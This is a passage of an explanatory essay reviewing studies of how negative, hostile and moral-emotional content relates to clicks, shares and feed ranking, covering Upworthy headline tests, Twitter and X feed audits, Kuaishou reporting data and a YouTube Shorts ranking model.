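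Five further experiments, with 8,369 participants, suggest that the effect of negative language depends on what readers want. People looking for credible information took it as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and engaged less. For people looking for enjoyment, it could make a story more appealing. People scrolling through a feed in the evening may more often want enjoyment, but that is a guess. Because the 2.3 per cent figure comes from one platform and the conflicting evidence from 398, it is better read as a result about Upworthy's visitors than as a rule about human attention.

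### Whether anger or group conflict wins the click

Robertson and colleagues also sorted emotional words by type, expecting words for anger, fear and sadness to raise clicks and words for joy to lower them. The table shows how the odds of a click change when the share of each type of word rises by one standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much headlines typically differ.

| Words expressing | Change in odds of a click per SD | Approximate 99% confidence interval |
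|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% | +0.3% to +0.9% |
| Anger | None detected | −0.3% to +0.2% |
| Fear | −0.7% | −0.9% to −0.4% |
| Joy | −0.9% | −1.2% to −0.6% |

Anger words didn't measurably raise clicks. Robertson and colleagues then tested whether they could rule out any effect larger than about 0.1 per cent in either direction, but the result was inconclusive, so a tiny effect remains possible. The upper end of the interval for anger is about 0.2 per cent, which is below the lower end of the interval for sadness, so if angry words attract clicks on Upworthy, they attract fewer than sad ones.

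This result fits poorly with the idea that arousal drives engagement, because sadness, a low-arousal emotion, raised clicks, while fear, a high-arousal one, lowered them. It fits better if arousal matters mainly for public acts. Clicks are private, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing also shows others their views.

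Counting words is a crude way to find anger, though. One Upworthy headline promised that a man's views on pot would "make both sides angry", which includes an angry word but probably enraged nobody. A calm sentence about a company that cheated its pensioners might enrage many people without using any angry words. Robertson and colleagues say that their results describe words and clicks, not what readers felt. In an exploratory analysis, headlines that scored highly on certain blends of emotion, including outrage, got more clicks. But headlines with more moral words got fewer, which doesn't fit a simple account in which outrage attracts clicks either.

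People also click before they read. A click shows that a headline made someone curious, but the archive doesn't record whether that person then read the story, closed it in disgust or came back the next day.

A popular article from October 2026, Lagidze's *If you think anger is what keeps us going back to outlets*, draws on these tests. Its headline cites 22,743 headline tests as evidence against the anger explanation and adds that researchers think the real hook is "the other side". That number is the size of Robertson and colleagues' sample before filtering. Lagidze reports their results accurately, including that they couldn't prove anger has no effect. The claim about the other side comes from a different paper, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden's *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), which studied how people share and react to posts on Facebook and Twitter.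 Neither study measured why people return to outlets that infuriate them, which is the subject of Lagidze's headline.

The Upworthy archive offers a more direct test of the group-conflict explanation. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* analyses 43,932 of its headlines. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3 per cent, mentioning a social or political identity raised it by 5.9 per cent, and doing both raised it by 9.9 per cent. The last figure is close to the sum of the first two, so combining negativity with identity had no extra effect on average.

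Negative language about an out-group, a group the speaker doesn't belong to, raised clicks by 14.1 per cent, while negative language about the speaker's own group raised them by 1.6 per cent. Hostility towards the other side therefore explains these clicks better than negativity in general, which should have had nearly as large an effect when aimed at the speaker's own group.

Anger may still matter. A headline attacking the other side may well make readers angry without using an angry word, though it may equally make them feel smug or amused. Editors also chose which groups to attack and how, so the headlines attacking out-groups may have been better written. If negative language has no average effect across 398 platforms, the 14.1 per cent figure may not apply to other sites.

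### Why people watch what they hate

Clicks on single headlines can't explain why someone would spend months following a person they despise. Gregory Martin, a Stanford political economist whom Lagidze interviewed, knows people who "seem, by revealed preference, to enjoy getting angry at a television", but he couldn't say why.

*The Road to Moral Superiority Was Paved with Hate-Watching* reports interviews with 23 college students about hate-watching. The students said it let them feel morally superior and confirmed what they already believed. Some wanted to understand "the other side". Some called it a guilty pleasure, sometimes an addictive one, and some used it to bond with other people.

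T Phillip Madison, who led the study, told Wired (Tomos, 2026) that most participants hate-watched either reality television or political and news figures. Several watched a trashy show or a politician's speech to "do commentary" with friends and family. They also spoke of an "adrenaline rush" and of feeling "riled up". Elizabeth Cohen, a media psychologist at West Virginia University, told Wired that humour is often mixed with the annoyance or contempt, which makes the experience closer to entertainment than to punishment.

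In these interviews, enjoyment, social talk and irritation overlapped as motives. The students enjoyed the irritation, and having somebody to share it with was part of the fun. A platform therefore cannot simply keep the viewing that comes from enjoyment and social talk and discount the viewing that comes from irritation. In the formula v + a, the endorsed value v rises with the arousal a for a viewer who likes being riled up. An engineer who managed to measure arousal and subtract it would remove something this viewer wants.

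Other students may have meant "addictive" literally and would rather stop. Twenty-three interviews can suggest that both kinds of viewer exist, but not how common either is. Students who can talk at length about their hate-watching have probably also thought about it more than most. The interviews concern programmes and public figures that people deliberately return to, and a user who gets drawn into one stranger's insulting post and then forgets it may have none of these motives.

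## Records of what people share, answer and watch

The students in those interviews could explain why they watch people they dislike. Platform logs cover millions of people but don't record their reasons, so researchers have to infer motives from which posts spread and how long people watch.

### Posts about the other party

Rathje and colleagues collected 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They classified the accounts as liberal or conservative and counted each post's mentions of politicians from either side and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing". For a conservative outlet, "Biden" is an out-group word and "Trump" an in-group word. The researchers also used standard dictionaries to count emotional words.

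They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others:

log(shares) ≈ b₀ + b₁ × out-group words + b₂ × in-group words + b₃ × negative words + …

The formula also includes the account's number of followers and whether the post has a link, picture or video. Software finds the values of b that best fit the data. Each b then estimates the difference between posts that are one such word apart and match on everything else in the formula. Because the formula predicts a logarithm, each extra word multiplies the expected shares by eᵇ. For out-group words this multiplier averaged 1.67. If a post with none typically got 100 shares, a similar post with one would get 167, and one with two would get 279.

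| One additional word | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| Out-group | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional, such as "hate" | +10% |
| In-group | +5%, not statistically significant |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Out-group words raised shares by 41 per cent for news outlets and 99 per cent for members of Congress. The pattern doesn't depend on mentions of Donald Trump alone, because general labels for the other side and the names of its lesser-known members of Congress also went with more sharing. On the Facebook pages of conservative outlets, however, in-group words raised shares about as much as out-group words did (37 and 35 per cent).

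A post can mention the other side without attacking it. One of the most popular posts from a liberal outlet, with 82,886 shares, announced that Trump had been impeached. To see how people felt about the posts, Rathje and colleagues looked at Facebook reactions. Each out-group word multiplied the number of "angry" reactions by 2.19 and had no clear effect on "love" reactions. On the news pages, each word also multiplied laughing reactions by between 2.5 and 2.9, so mockery probably explains some of the sharing.

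You can't tell from an angry-face reaction what the person is angry about. A Democrat who presses it under a Democratic senator's post about a Republican bill is probably angry about the bill and glad to have heard of it. A Republican who presses it under the same post may be angry with the senator. Rathje and colleagues couldn't see who had reacted. They point out that people say they don't want political leaders to express partisan hostility, and Rathje studied this mismatch between what people say they want and what they engage with in a 2023 opinion survey.

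The pattern also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts by partisan accounts in 2024, when hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement. After the July attempt to assassinate Trump, and again after Joe Biden left the presidential race, solidarity with one's own side predicted engagement much better than it had before.

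### What a share count combines

A post's share count depends on how many people see it and how likely they are to share it. Suppose 10,000 people see an ordinary post by a senator and 1 per cent share it, giving 100 shares. If 13,900 people see a post that names an opponent and 1.2 per cent share it, that post gets 167 shares. That is 67 per cent more, as in Rathje and colleagues' average, but readers are only 20 per cent more likely to share it. The rest of the increase comes from wider reach. The reach figures and sharing rates in this example are invented, and nobody outside the platforms can replace them with real ones, because public data include how often each post was shared but not how many people saw it.

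Wider reach may itself result from readers' choices. If the first few hundred readers share a post slightly more than usual, their followers see it and the recommender may rank it higher for everyone else. A small difference in taste can then become a large difference in shares.

Share counts also depend on who follows the post's author. People who follow a senator mostly support that senator, and they chose to hear from a partisan. Including the number of followers in a regression adjusts for the size of this audience but not for what it likes. Milli and colleagues could control for whom each user follows in their audit of Twitter, but researchers who have only share counts cannot. The counts leave out everyone who saw the post, disliked it and scrolled on.

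### The dispute over moral-emotional words

Moral-emotional words, such as "shame" and "evil", express a feeling and a moral judgement at once. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Tweets had about 20 per cent more retweets for each moral-emotional word they contained, a pattern Brady, Wills and colleagues called "moral contagion". Purely moral or purely emotional words made less difference.

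Tweets with positive words were sometimes shared more than those with negative words. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92 per cent more retweets and each negative one with 13 per cent fewer. Angry words were associated with more retweets about climate change but fewer about same-sex marriage. Sad words were associated with fewer retweets on all three topics, by 27 per cent on average, although they had raised clicks at Upworthy. The result for sad words fits the suggestion that arousal matters more for public sharing than for private clicks, but the mixed result for anger does not.

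Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's politics. In tweets about gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among people on the tweet author's side than among opponents, so much of the sharing probably came from people who agreed with the tweet. The retweet counts would not include angry replies from opponents.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, got the same result from the original data but not from most of the six other sets of tweets they tried. They also tested a deliberately absurd alternative predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. The table shows the change in sharing before they controlled for factors such as the tweet author's number of followers.

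| Topic | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No clear change | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No clear change | −11% |

Only the COVID-19 and Mueller collections contained enough information to add the original study's controls. With those controls, the effect of moral-emotional words stayed at 27 per cent for the Mueller report and fell to a statistically insignificant 1 per cent for COVID-19.

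The letter Z is not a plausible cause of retweets. Longer tweets contain more of every letter and may also say more worth sharing, but this can't be the whole explanation. Burton and colleagues reran the analysis on the three largest collections with many combinations of controls, including tweet length, and both with and without the most popular tweets. The typical effect of the three letters stayed positive in all three collections. The typical effect of moral-emotional words was positive in two and slightly negative for #MeToo. They conclude that correlations in such data are poor evidence of what causes sharing, but they do not conclude that moral contagion doesn't exist.

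Their failures to find the effect are not equally strong evidence against it. The Women's March data are compatible with anything from 23 per cent fewer shares per moral-emotional word to 38 per cent more, so they hardly contradict an increase of 20 per cent. The election collection contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show how popular tweets differ from ignored ones. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because it comes from a large collection and is in the opposite direction.

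Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the 2017 analysis on 849,266 new tweets, following a preregistered plan, and found 15 per cent more sharing per moral-emotional word. The new topics included the killing of George Floyd and the dispute over masks, according to Hendrix (2021) in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*. The researchers then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 19.

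This is good evidence that moral-emotional words usually accompany somewhat more sharing of political messages. It answers only part of the objection, because pooling correlations gives a more precise average but doesn't show what causes it. Burton and colleagues had also argued that registering a plan doesn't help much when many other plans would have been equally defensible. Experiments by Brady and Van Bavel (2025) test causation more directly, and indicate that moral-emotional wording itself affects what people say they would share. They also found that partisans who share such messages look more committed to their party and less open-minded. A user may well endorse sharing something to gain that reputation.

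Measuring morality with a language model instead of a dictionary gives larger effects. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the moral content of tweets in nine collections, the six from Burton and colleagues and the three from 2017. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of them, and more than three times as many in several. But these figures are for moral content in general, so they don't test the claim about moral-emotional words. The paper's dictionary results also seem to mix measures. They match the published figures for purely moral words in the 2017 collections, but match those for moral-emotional words in most of the others.

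Outside partisan argument, positive words can attract more shares than negative ones. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that tweets about COVID-19 research got 7.5 per cent more retweets for each positive word, with no clear change for negative words.

As with the Upworthy headlines, word counts don't measure what anyone felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they posted, and compared the answers with what readers perceived. Readers tended to see more outrage than the users reported. If people misjudge a writer's anger from the text, counting words is unlikely to be a good way to estimate the reader's.

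Sharing a post about a cause also differs from acting on it. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign* describes a study of 1.2 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Outraged wording helped posts spread but didn't reliably bring signatures. A recommender that counted only reposts would overestimate how much people wanted to act on what they shared.

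### Videos that people reported

Video logs sometimes record that a viewer explicitly rejected a video, as well as how long they watched it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses a month of 2022 data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 300 million daily users. The analysis covers 7,601 people who had pressed "Report" or "Do not recommend" at least once. The paper uses "reporting" for both actions, so a reported video may be harmful or merely unwanted.

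Even these people rarely reported videos, and 60 per cent of them reported fewer than one in every thousand they saw. The share of a video that people watched had much the same distribution whether or not they reported it. Many views of both kinds ended almost at once, and others lasted to the end or beyond.

About 2.6 per cent of the videos people watched were ones they had seen before. The table shows average viewing times for these repeats.

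| What the user did | Share of repeated videos | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reported the video | 99.79% | 2.71 s | 10.48 s |
| Reported it only the second time | 0.11% | 0.50 s | 10.73 s |
| Reported it both times | 0.07% | 7.74 s | 7.85 s |

Users watched the videos in the middle row about twenty times as long when they rejected them as when they first saw them. De Toni and colleagues suggest that users may examine undesirable videos more thoroughly before reporting them. They also suggest that users may have skipped these videos at first, or found reporting too much trouble. A recommender trained on viewing time would count the longer second view in the video's favour.

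The top row makes this much less striking, because people also watched videos they never reported almost four times as long the second time. Those second views were on average only a quarter of a second shorter than the ones in the middle row. Longer second views are therefore normal on Kuaishou and don't indicate that unwanted material has a special pull. Some people may have gone back to a video on purpose. The middle row differs in the first view, which lasted zero seconds in at least three quarters of cases. Most of these users had hardly seen the video before, so they had little to object to.

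Reporting a video could also lengthen its recorded viewing time. Reporting on Kuaishou takes several taps, and if the clip keeps playing while the user looks for the button, the log includes those seconds. Videos that users reported twice had nearly the same viewing time both times, which would be expected if reporting takes a fairly fixed time. But this is only weak evidence because individual times varied so widely.

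De Toni and colleagues propose a filter that uses the rare reports to limit unwanted videos. The system scores each candidate video for a user and drops those below a cut-off, λ. To choose λ, it uses past data from n users that it did not use for training, and takes the lowest cut-off that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R(λ) is the average share of recommended videos that those users reported, and α is the highest share the platform will accept. With 999 users and a limit of 2 per cent, R(λ) can be at most about 1.9 per cent. This margin guarantees that the share stays within the limit on average for new users, provided they resemble the original users.

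When the filter drops videos, it fills the gaps in the feed with videos that the user has already seen and not reported. It can also require that the user watched more than a certain share of each one. In tests on the logged data, the filter exceeded its limit without this requirement, because users reported some of the repeats. Requiring any viewing time above zero was enough to fix that, which makes sense because users had at first skipped many of the videos they later reported.

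The filter makes the feed more repetitive and the rankings somewhat worse. Its guarantee also covers only what people report. If a hate-watcher finishes every video and never reports any, those videos would appear safe for the filter to use as replacements.

### Separating viewing time from preference

In *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Google tried to estimate preference by combining many signals. Their model ranks videos on Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. It treats viewing time, likes, dislikes and survey answers as imperfect measurements of a "latent value" that nobody observes directly.

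One part of the model predicts behaviour from the video's length, the user's habits and the current session, without considering whether the video suits the user. The other part accounts for the behaviour that the first part doesn't predict. People usually watch longer videos for more seconds, so watching 12 seconds of a one-minute clip counts as weaker evidence of interest than watching all of a 12-second clip.

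The model divides the remainder into three factors: how much the user will watch, how likely the user is to respond actively, and whether the response will be favourable. Chang and colleagues call the third factor valence. They infer it from likes, dislikes and surveys, so it is closer to the endorsed value v in the earlier formula than to a pleasant feeling.

The ranking score uses the viewing and valence factors but leaves out the tendency to respond, because a strong response could be for or against the video. This omission is meant to avoid counting an angry reply as interest.

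Videos that people liked and videos that they disliked had about the same estimate on the viewing factor, but their valence estimates were 1.7 to 2.0 SD apart. The engineers trained the valence factor on likes and dislikes, so it had to separate them to some extent. The similarity on the viewing factor is more informative, because it suggests that expected viewing on Shorts is a poor predictor of whether someone who reacts to a video will like or dislike it.

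In tests on past data, the new model predicted likes and viewing time better than YouTube's existing one, but was slightly worse at predicting whether people would finish a video. Dislikes remained very hard to predict, though the score rose from 0.0038 to 0.0054 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a 14-day experiment on the live platform, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. Chang and colleagues don't explain how YouTube calculates that measure, so the gain could reflect survey answers, likes or something else.

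The model corrects viewing time for a video's length and a user's habits, but it doesn't separately correct for anger or morbid curiosity. If a user watches an infuriating clip to the end and presses nothing, the viewing factor still raises the scores of similar clips unless dislikes or poor survey ratings offset it.

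## Audits comparing feeds with what users say they want

YouTube's engineers could combine viewing time with survey answers, but researchers outside a platform usually have neither. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the posts in their feeds, then compare those posts with another feed or with the volunteers' own survey answers. Researchers call this an audit.

### Twitter's choices against the newest tweets

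Smitha Milli and colleagues ran the audit that comes closest to testing whether people endorse what a ranking algorithm gives them, and published the results in a journal in 2025. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let an extension collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from each person's reverse-chronological feed. The extension covered the screen while it worked, so nobody saw the tweets early.

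Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and hostility and said how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Many took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

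For each person, Milli and colleagues subtracted the average rating of the chronological tweets from the average rating of the algorithm's tweets. They averaged these differences over everyone and divided by the SD of people's chronological averages:

effect = average of (algorithm − chronological) / SD of chronological averages

Participants rated tweet authors' anger from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The difference was 0.188, or 0.47 SD, which is close to what researchers usually call a medium effect. But that SD, about 0.40, is for averages over ten or more tweets, which vary much less than single tweets do. Compared with the variation between single tweets, the difference is only about 0.2 SD.

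Among political tweets, the difference in authors' anger was larger, at 0.75 SD. Milli and colleagues' supplement gives the raw percentages for political tweets, which are easier to picture.

| Political tweets | Chronological feed | Algorithm's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Author at least slightly angry | 52% | 62% |
| Author hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |
| Reader at least slightly angry | 47% | 51% |
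| Reader felt worse about the other side | 34% | 38% |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | 60% | 56% |
| Reader did not want tweets like it | 16% | 22% |

Across all tweets, the algorithm's feed contained more out-group animosity (0.24 SD) and made people feel worse about their political out-group (−0.17 SD). It also made readers slightly happier (0.12 SD), but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the designs that bring users back. All four feelings increased, which fits the idea that ranking by engagement favours emotionally arousing tweets, though anger rose the most.

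Overall, participants wanted 65 per cent of the algorithm's tweets and 63 per cent of the chronological feed's, an effect of 0.06 SD. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so these ratings are evidence of a gap between revealed and stated preference.

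The gap is modest, though. Most people still wanted most of the algorithm's political tweets. The animosity figures imply that roughly a quarter of all the tweets were political, so six more unwanted tweets per hundred political ones amount to only one or two per hundred overall. The algorithm's non-political tweets offset this difference, since people rejected 13 per cent of the tweets in each feed.

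The survey could also have missed some of the algorithm's benefits. People could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so a tweet they loved got the same score as one they mildly wanted. If the algorithm replaced tweets people mildly wanted with tweets they loved, the ratings would not show it.

The order of the questions could have had the opposite effect. Participants said whether they wanted a political tweet just after judging whether it was hostile and how it made them feel about each side. Someone who has just labelled a tweet hostile may feel awkward about saying they want it. This could have affected the algorithm's feed more because it had more hostile tweets.

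### What else differed between the feeds

The algorithm's feed may look angrier partly because of what fills the chronological feed. A feed of the newest tweets gives the most space to the accounts that post most often, which are often news agencies and shops advertising special offers. Reuters appeared 532 times in participants' chronological feeds and only 14 times in the algorithm's. Tweets averaged about 0.4 links in the chronological feeds and 0.1 in the algorithm's. Agency headlines rarely express anger, so almost any ranking that limited prolific accounts might look angrier than a chronological feed.

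Elon Musk's tweets also complicate the comparison. They appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the algorithm's, where they made up about 8 per cent of the tweets. No other account gained nearly as much. The newsletter Platformer reported that month that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the feeds came from that change rather than from how users reacted.

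Musk's tweets may also help explain why the algorithm doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets shown to left-leaning participants, from 8 per cent in their chronological feeds to 16 per cent. For right-leaning participants, left-leaning tweets made up 21 per cent of political tweets in both feeds.

Milli and colleagues checked the readers' judgements by having GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets. Its labels also showed more anger, partisanship and animosity in the algorithm's feed. For political tweets, the difference in anger was 1.47 SD, nearly twice the readers' figure. GPT-4 was given only text, without pictures or linked articles, and its labels can't verify readers' answers about what they felt and wanted, which matter most here.

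The participants were paid volunteers from an online work platform who agreed to install an extension. Seventy-seven per cent leaned left, and 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent of the Twitter users in a large American election survey. The results may describe young left-leaning users better than others. The audit also compared feeds at single moments, so it can't show whether the algorithm had already changed what people write or whom they follow. If the algorithm had done so, the chronological feed would contain some of its influence too.

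### Ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build a third feed for each person. They gave every tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and picked the ten highest-scoring tweets from the pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random. In a variation, they subtracted half a point from hostile tweets. A hostile tweet that someone wanted scored 0.5, more than a calm tweet the person was indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets with the same rating.

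The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in SDs.

| | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by ratings | Ranked by ratings, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feelings about the out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

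Ranking tweets by users' ratings removed about three quarters of the extra anger, but part of that reduction came from the mix of tweets being ranked. Half the pool came from the calmer chronological feed, so ten tweets picked at random from the whole pool would have had about half the original difference, or 0.24 SD. The ratings account for the further drop from about 0.24 to 0.11 SD.

The feed ranked by ratings also contained less animosity, but nearly all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 34 per cent of political tweets in the algorithm's feed and 33 per cent in the feed ranked by ratings. A Democrat who could choose tweet by tweet would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats and about as many Democrats insulting Republicans.

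About three quarters of the hostile tweets in the algorithm's feed attacked people whom the reader also opposed, and readers seemed content to keep those. They wanted less hostility aimed at themselves. This weakens the view that feeds serve people hostility they don't want. If what readers say they want is a fair guide to what they endorse, only a minority of the hostile tweets went against their wishes.

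But hostility may not be why readers wanted those tweets. When the ranking put less hostile tweets first among those with tied ratings, the share of political tweets attacking the other side halved to 17 per cent, and people's average rating of the feed stayed the same. So the pool contained enough calmer tweets that people wanted just as much, at least on a three-point scale.

Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion partly by reflex and reject that preference when they think about it, but favour their own party deliberately.

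The pool of about twenty tweets limits these findings, because a platform can choose from thousands, including polite tweets from the other side that readers might have welcomed. Milli and colleagues planned their main comparison in advance but not this analysis, and nobody used the new feeds.

### Toxic tweets from followed accounts

In Milli and colleagues' audit, 43 per cent of authors in the algorithm's feed were people the participants did not follow, compared with 31 per cent in the chronological feed. Some of the extra anger could therefore have come from people they did not follow, even if the algorithm was neutral towards the accounts they did.

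Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, avoided this problem by measuring amplification only among tweets from followed accounts. Their volunteers were mostly French and used Twitter on a computer, and the main analysis covered 463 of them. An extension recorded what appeared on their screens over several weeks, and the researchers compared it with what the accounts they followed had published:

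amplification = (share of the feed / share of everything published − 1) × 100%

Toxic tweets, meaning those with insults, threats or obscenities, made up about 2.2 per cent of what followed accounts published but about 3.3 per cent of the feed, an amplification of 48.7 per cent. The feed amplified negative tweets by 5.8 per cent and reduced neutral ones by 8.7 per cent. It amplified positive tweets by 2 per cent, which could be chance.

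The algorithm therefore favoured toxic tweets among accounts that people had chosen to follow, though only about one in thirty tweets was toxic. Software labelled the tweets, and it is worse than a person at telling an insult from a joke between friends. Accounts posting more than ten tweets a day also lost about 22 per cent of their share, so fewer routine announcements may explain part of the fall in neutral tweets, as in the American audit.

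Across Twitter, toxic tweets got more than twice as many replies and more than twice as many likes per view as other tweets. The replies fit the idea that angry responses push toxic tweets up the feed. But someone who likes an insult probably isn't the person it offended, so the algorithm could have been responding to approval.

Amplification rose with the reply rate only up to a point. Tweets with replies on more than 1.67 per cent of views appeared 97 per cent less often than their share of published tweets would predict. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter stops recommending very popular tweets to make room for new ones. Low reach could also cause the high reply rate, because if the algorithm shows a tweet to hardly anyone except the author's friends, a few replies are enough for a very high rate.

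The audit found little sign that Twitter filled people's feeds with opponents they followed. Centre-left participants saw 31 per cent fewer tweets from the right-leaning accounts they followed than those accounts' share of published tweets would predict. The opponents they saw were mostly accounts they did not follow. Far-right tweets were 3.7 times as common among recommended tweets from those accounts as among tweets from accounts they followed. By the same measure, the 33 centre-right participants saw 88 per cent more tweets from followed accounts further to the right, with a wide margin of error.

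Bouchaud and colleagues confirmed that Twitter amplified hostile material, but they did not ask anyone to rate the tweets, so their audit cannot show whether people wanted that material.

### People's values and X's feed

A preference about one tweet may be a passing reaction. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a more lasting standard, people's values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, chosen to match the national population on ethnicity, gender and party. Each user completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism. A browser extension collected both their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and their "Following" feed.

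A language model then labelled the values each post expressed. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes how researchers built this method from 32,370 judgements by 1,079 people on 5,211 posts. People often saw different values in the same post, so the model adjusts its labels to the individual reader. People agreed with its labels more than with one another. This result is useful, but the test is not very demanding if people disagreed a lot.

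Epstein and colleagues estimated how much each value in a post from a followed account raised or lowered its chance of reaching the "For You" feed. They then compared the order of these 19 effects with the order in which each person ranked the values, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a woman ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, rules, while her feed favours nature, tradition, rules, caring. Moving just caring from first to last gives differences of 3, 1, 1 and 1, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is negative, at −0.2.

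Before ranking, the average correlation between people's values and the posts by accounts they followed was +0.302. For what X's algorithm amplified, it was −0.150. People had therefore chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but when X's ranking selected from those accounts' posts, it slightly favored posts that conflicted with those values.

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
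|---|---|---|
| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X amplified, in a repeat study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts the person liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the person reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues replicated the result for Democrats in a preregistered study. The figure for Republicans was close to zero in both studies and changed sign, so there is little evidence that X's ranking went against their values.

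The negative average could also arise without X misjudging each user separately. Epstein and colleagues estimated amplification with a regression that pooled people's feeds, so the correlations seem to compare each person's values with the algorithm's general tendency. The algorithm tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring and being dependable. Anyone who ranks caring above tradition would therefore get a negative correlation, whatever X had learned about that person. The data also come from the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when posts about security and order may have been unusually common and popular.

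None of these measurements concerns anger, and the values a post expresses don't show whether it is angry. A gentle post about a village festival expresses tradition, and a furious one about neglect in a nursing home expresses caring. People may also be glad to have read a post that conflicts with their values, just as they may be glad to have read an angry one.

Users noticed only some of the mismatch. When asked which values they thought the algorithm promoted, users in both parties described a feed closer to their own values than their actual feed was. Democrats again reported a poorer match than Republicans.

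### Whether replies explain the mismatch

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies cause the problem. People mostly like and repost what agrees with their values, but they also reply to posts to argue. A large weight on replies would turn those arguments into a feedback loop.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university institute that helped fund the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study found the reverse for likes and reposts. 404 Media correctly reported that the mismatch was in replies.

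Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but they could still strongly affect ranking if they had a large weight. Suppose a user posts 7 replies and gives 93 likes. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, which counted a reply as much as 27 likes, replies would contribute two thirds of the total (189 of 282). Under X's August 2026 weights, they would contribute 43 per cent. Nobody outside the company knows the weights X used in autumn 2024, and the real system applies weights to predicted actions, not past ones.

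The evidence about replies is thin. Epstein and colleagues had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies that 149 people made in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. If 6.8 per cent of these were replies, the figures for the two parties together rest on about 65 replies. A few Democrats who often argued in replies could have produced the negative correlation.

The sizes of the correlations also don't match. Democrats' replies had a correlation of −0.070 with their values, while what X amplified had one of −0.229. A ranking that learned only from their own behaviour would combine replies, whose correlation was slightly negative, with likes and reposts, whose correlations were clearly positive, so it is unlikely to be more negative than replies alone. Rank correlations don't simply add up, so this doesn't rule the explanation out, but it suggests that something else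 contributed.

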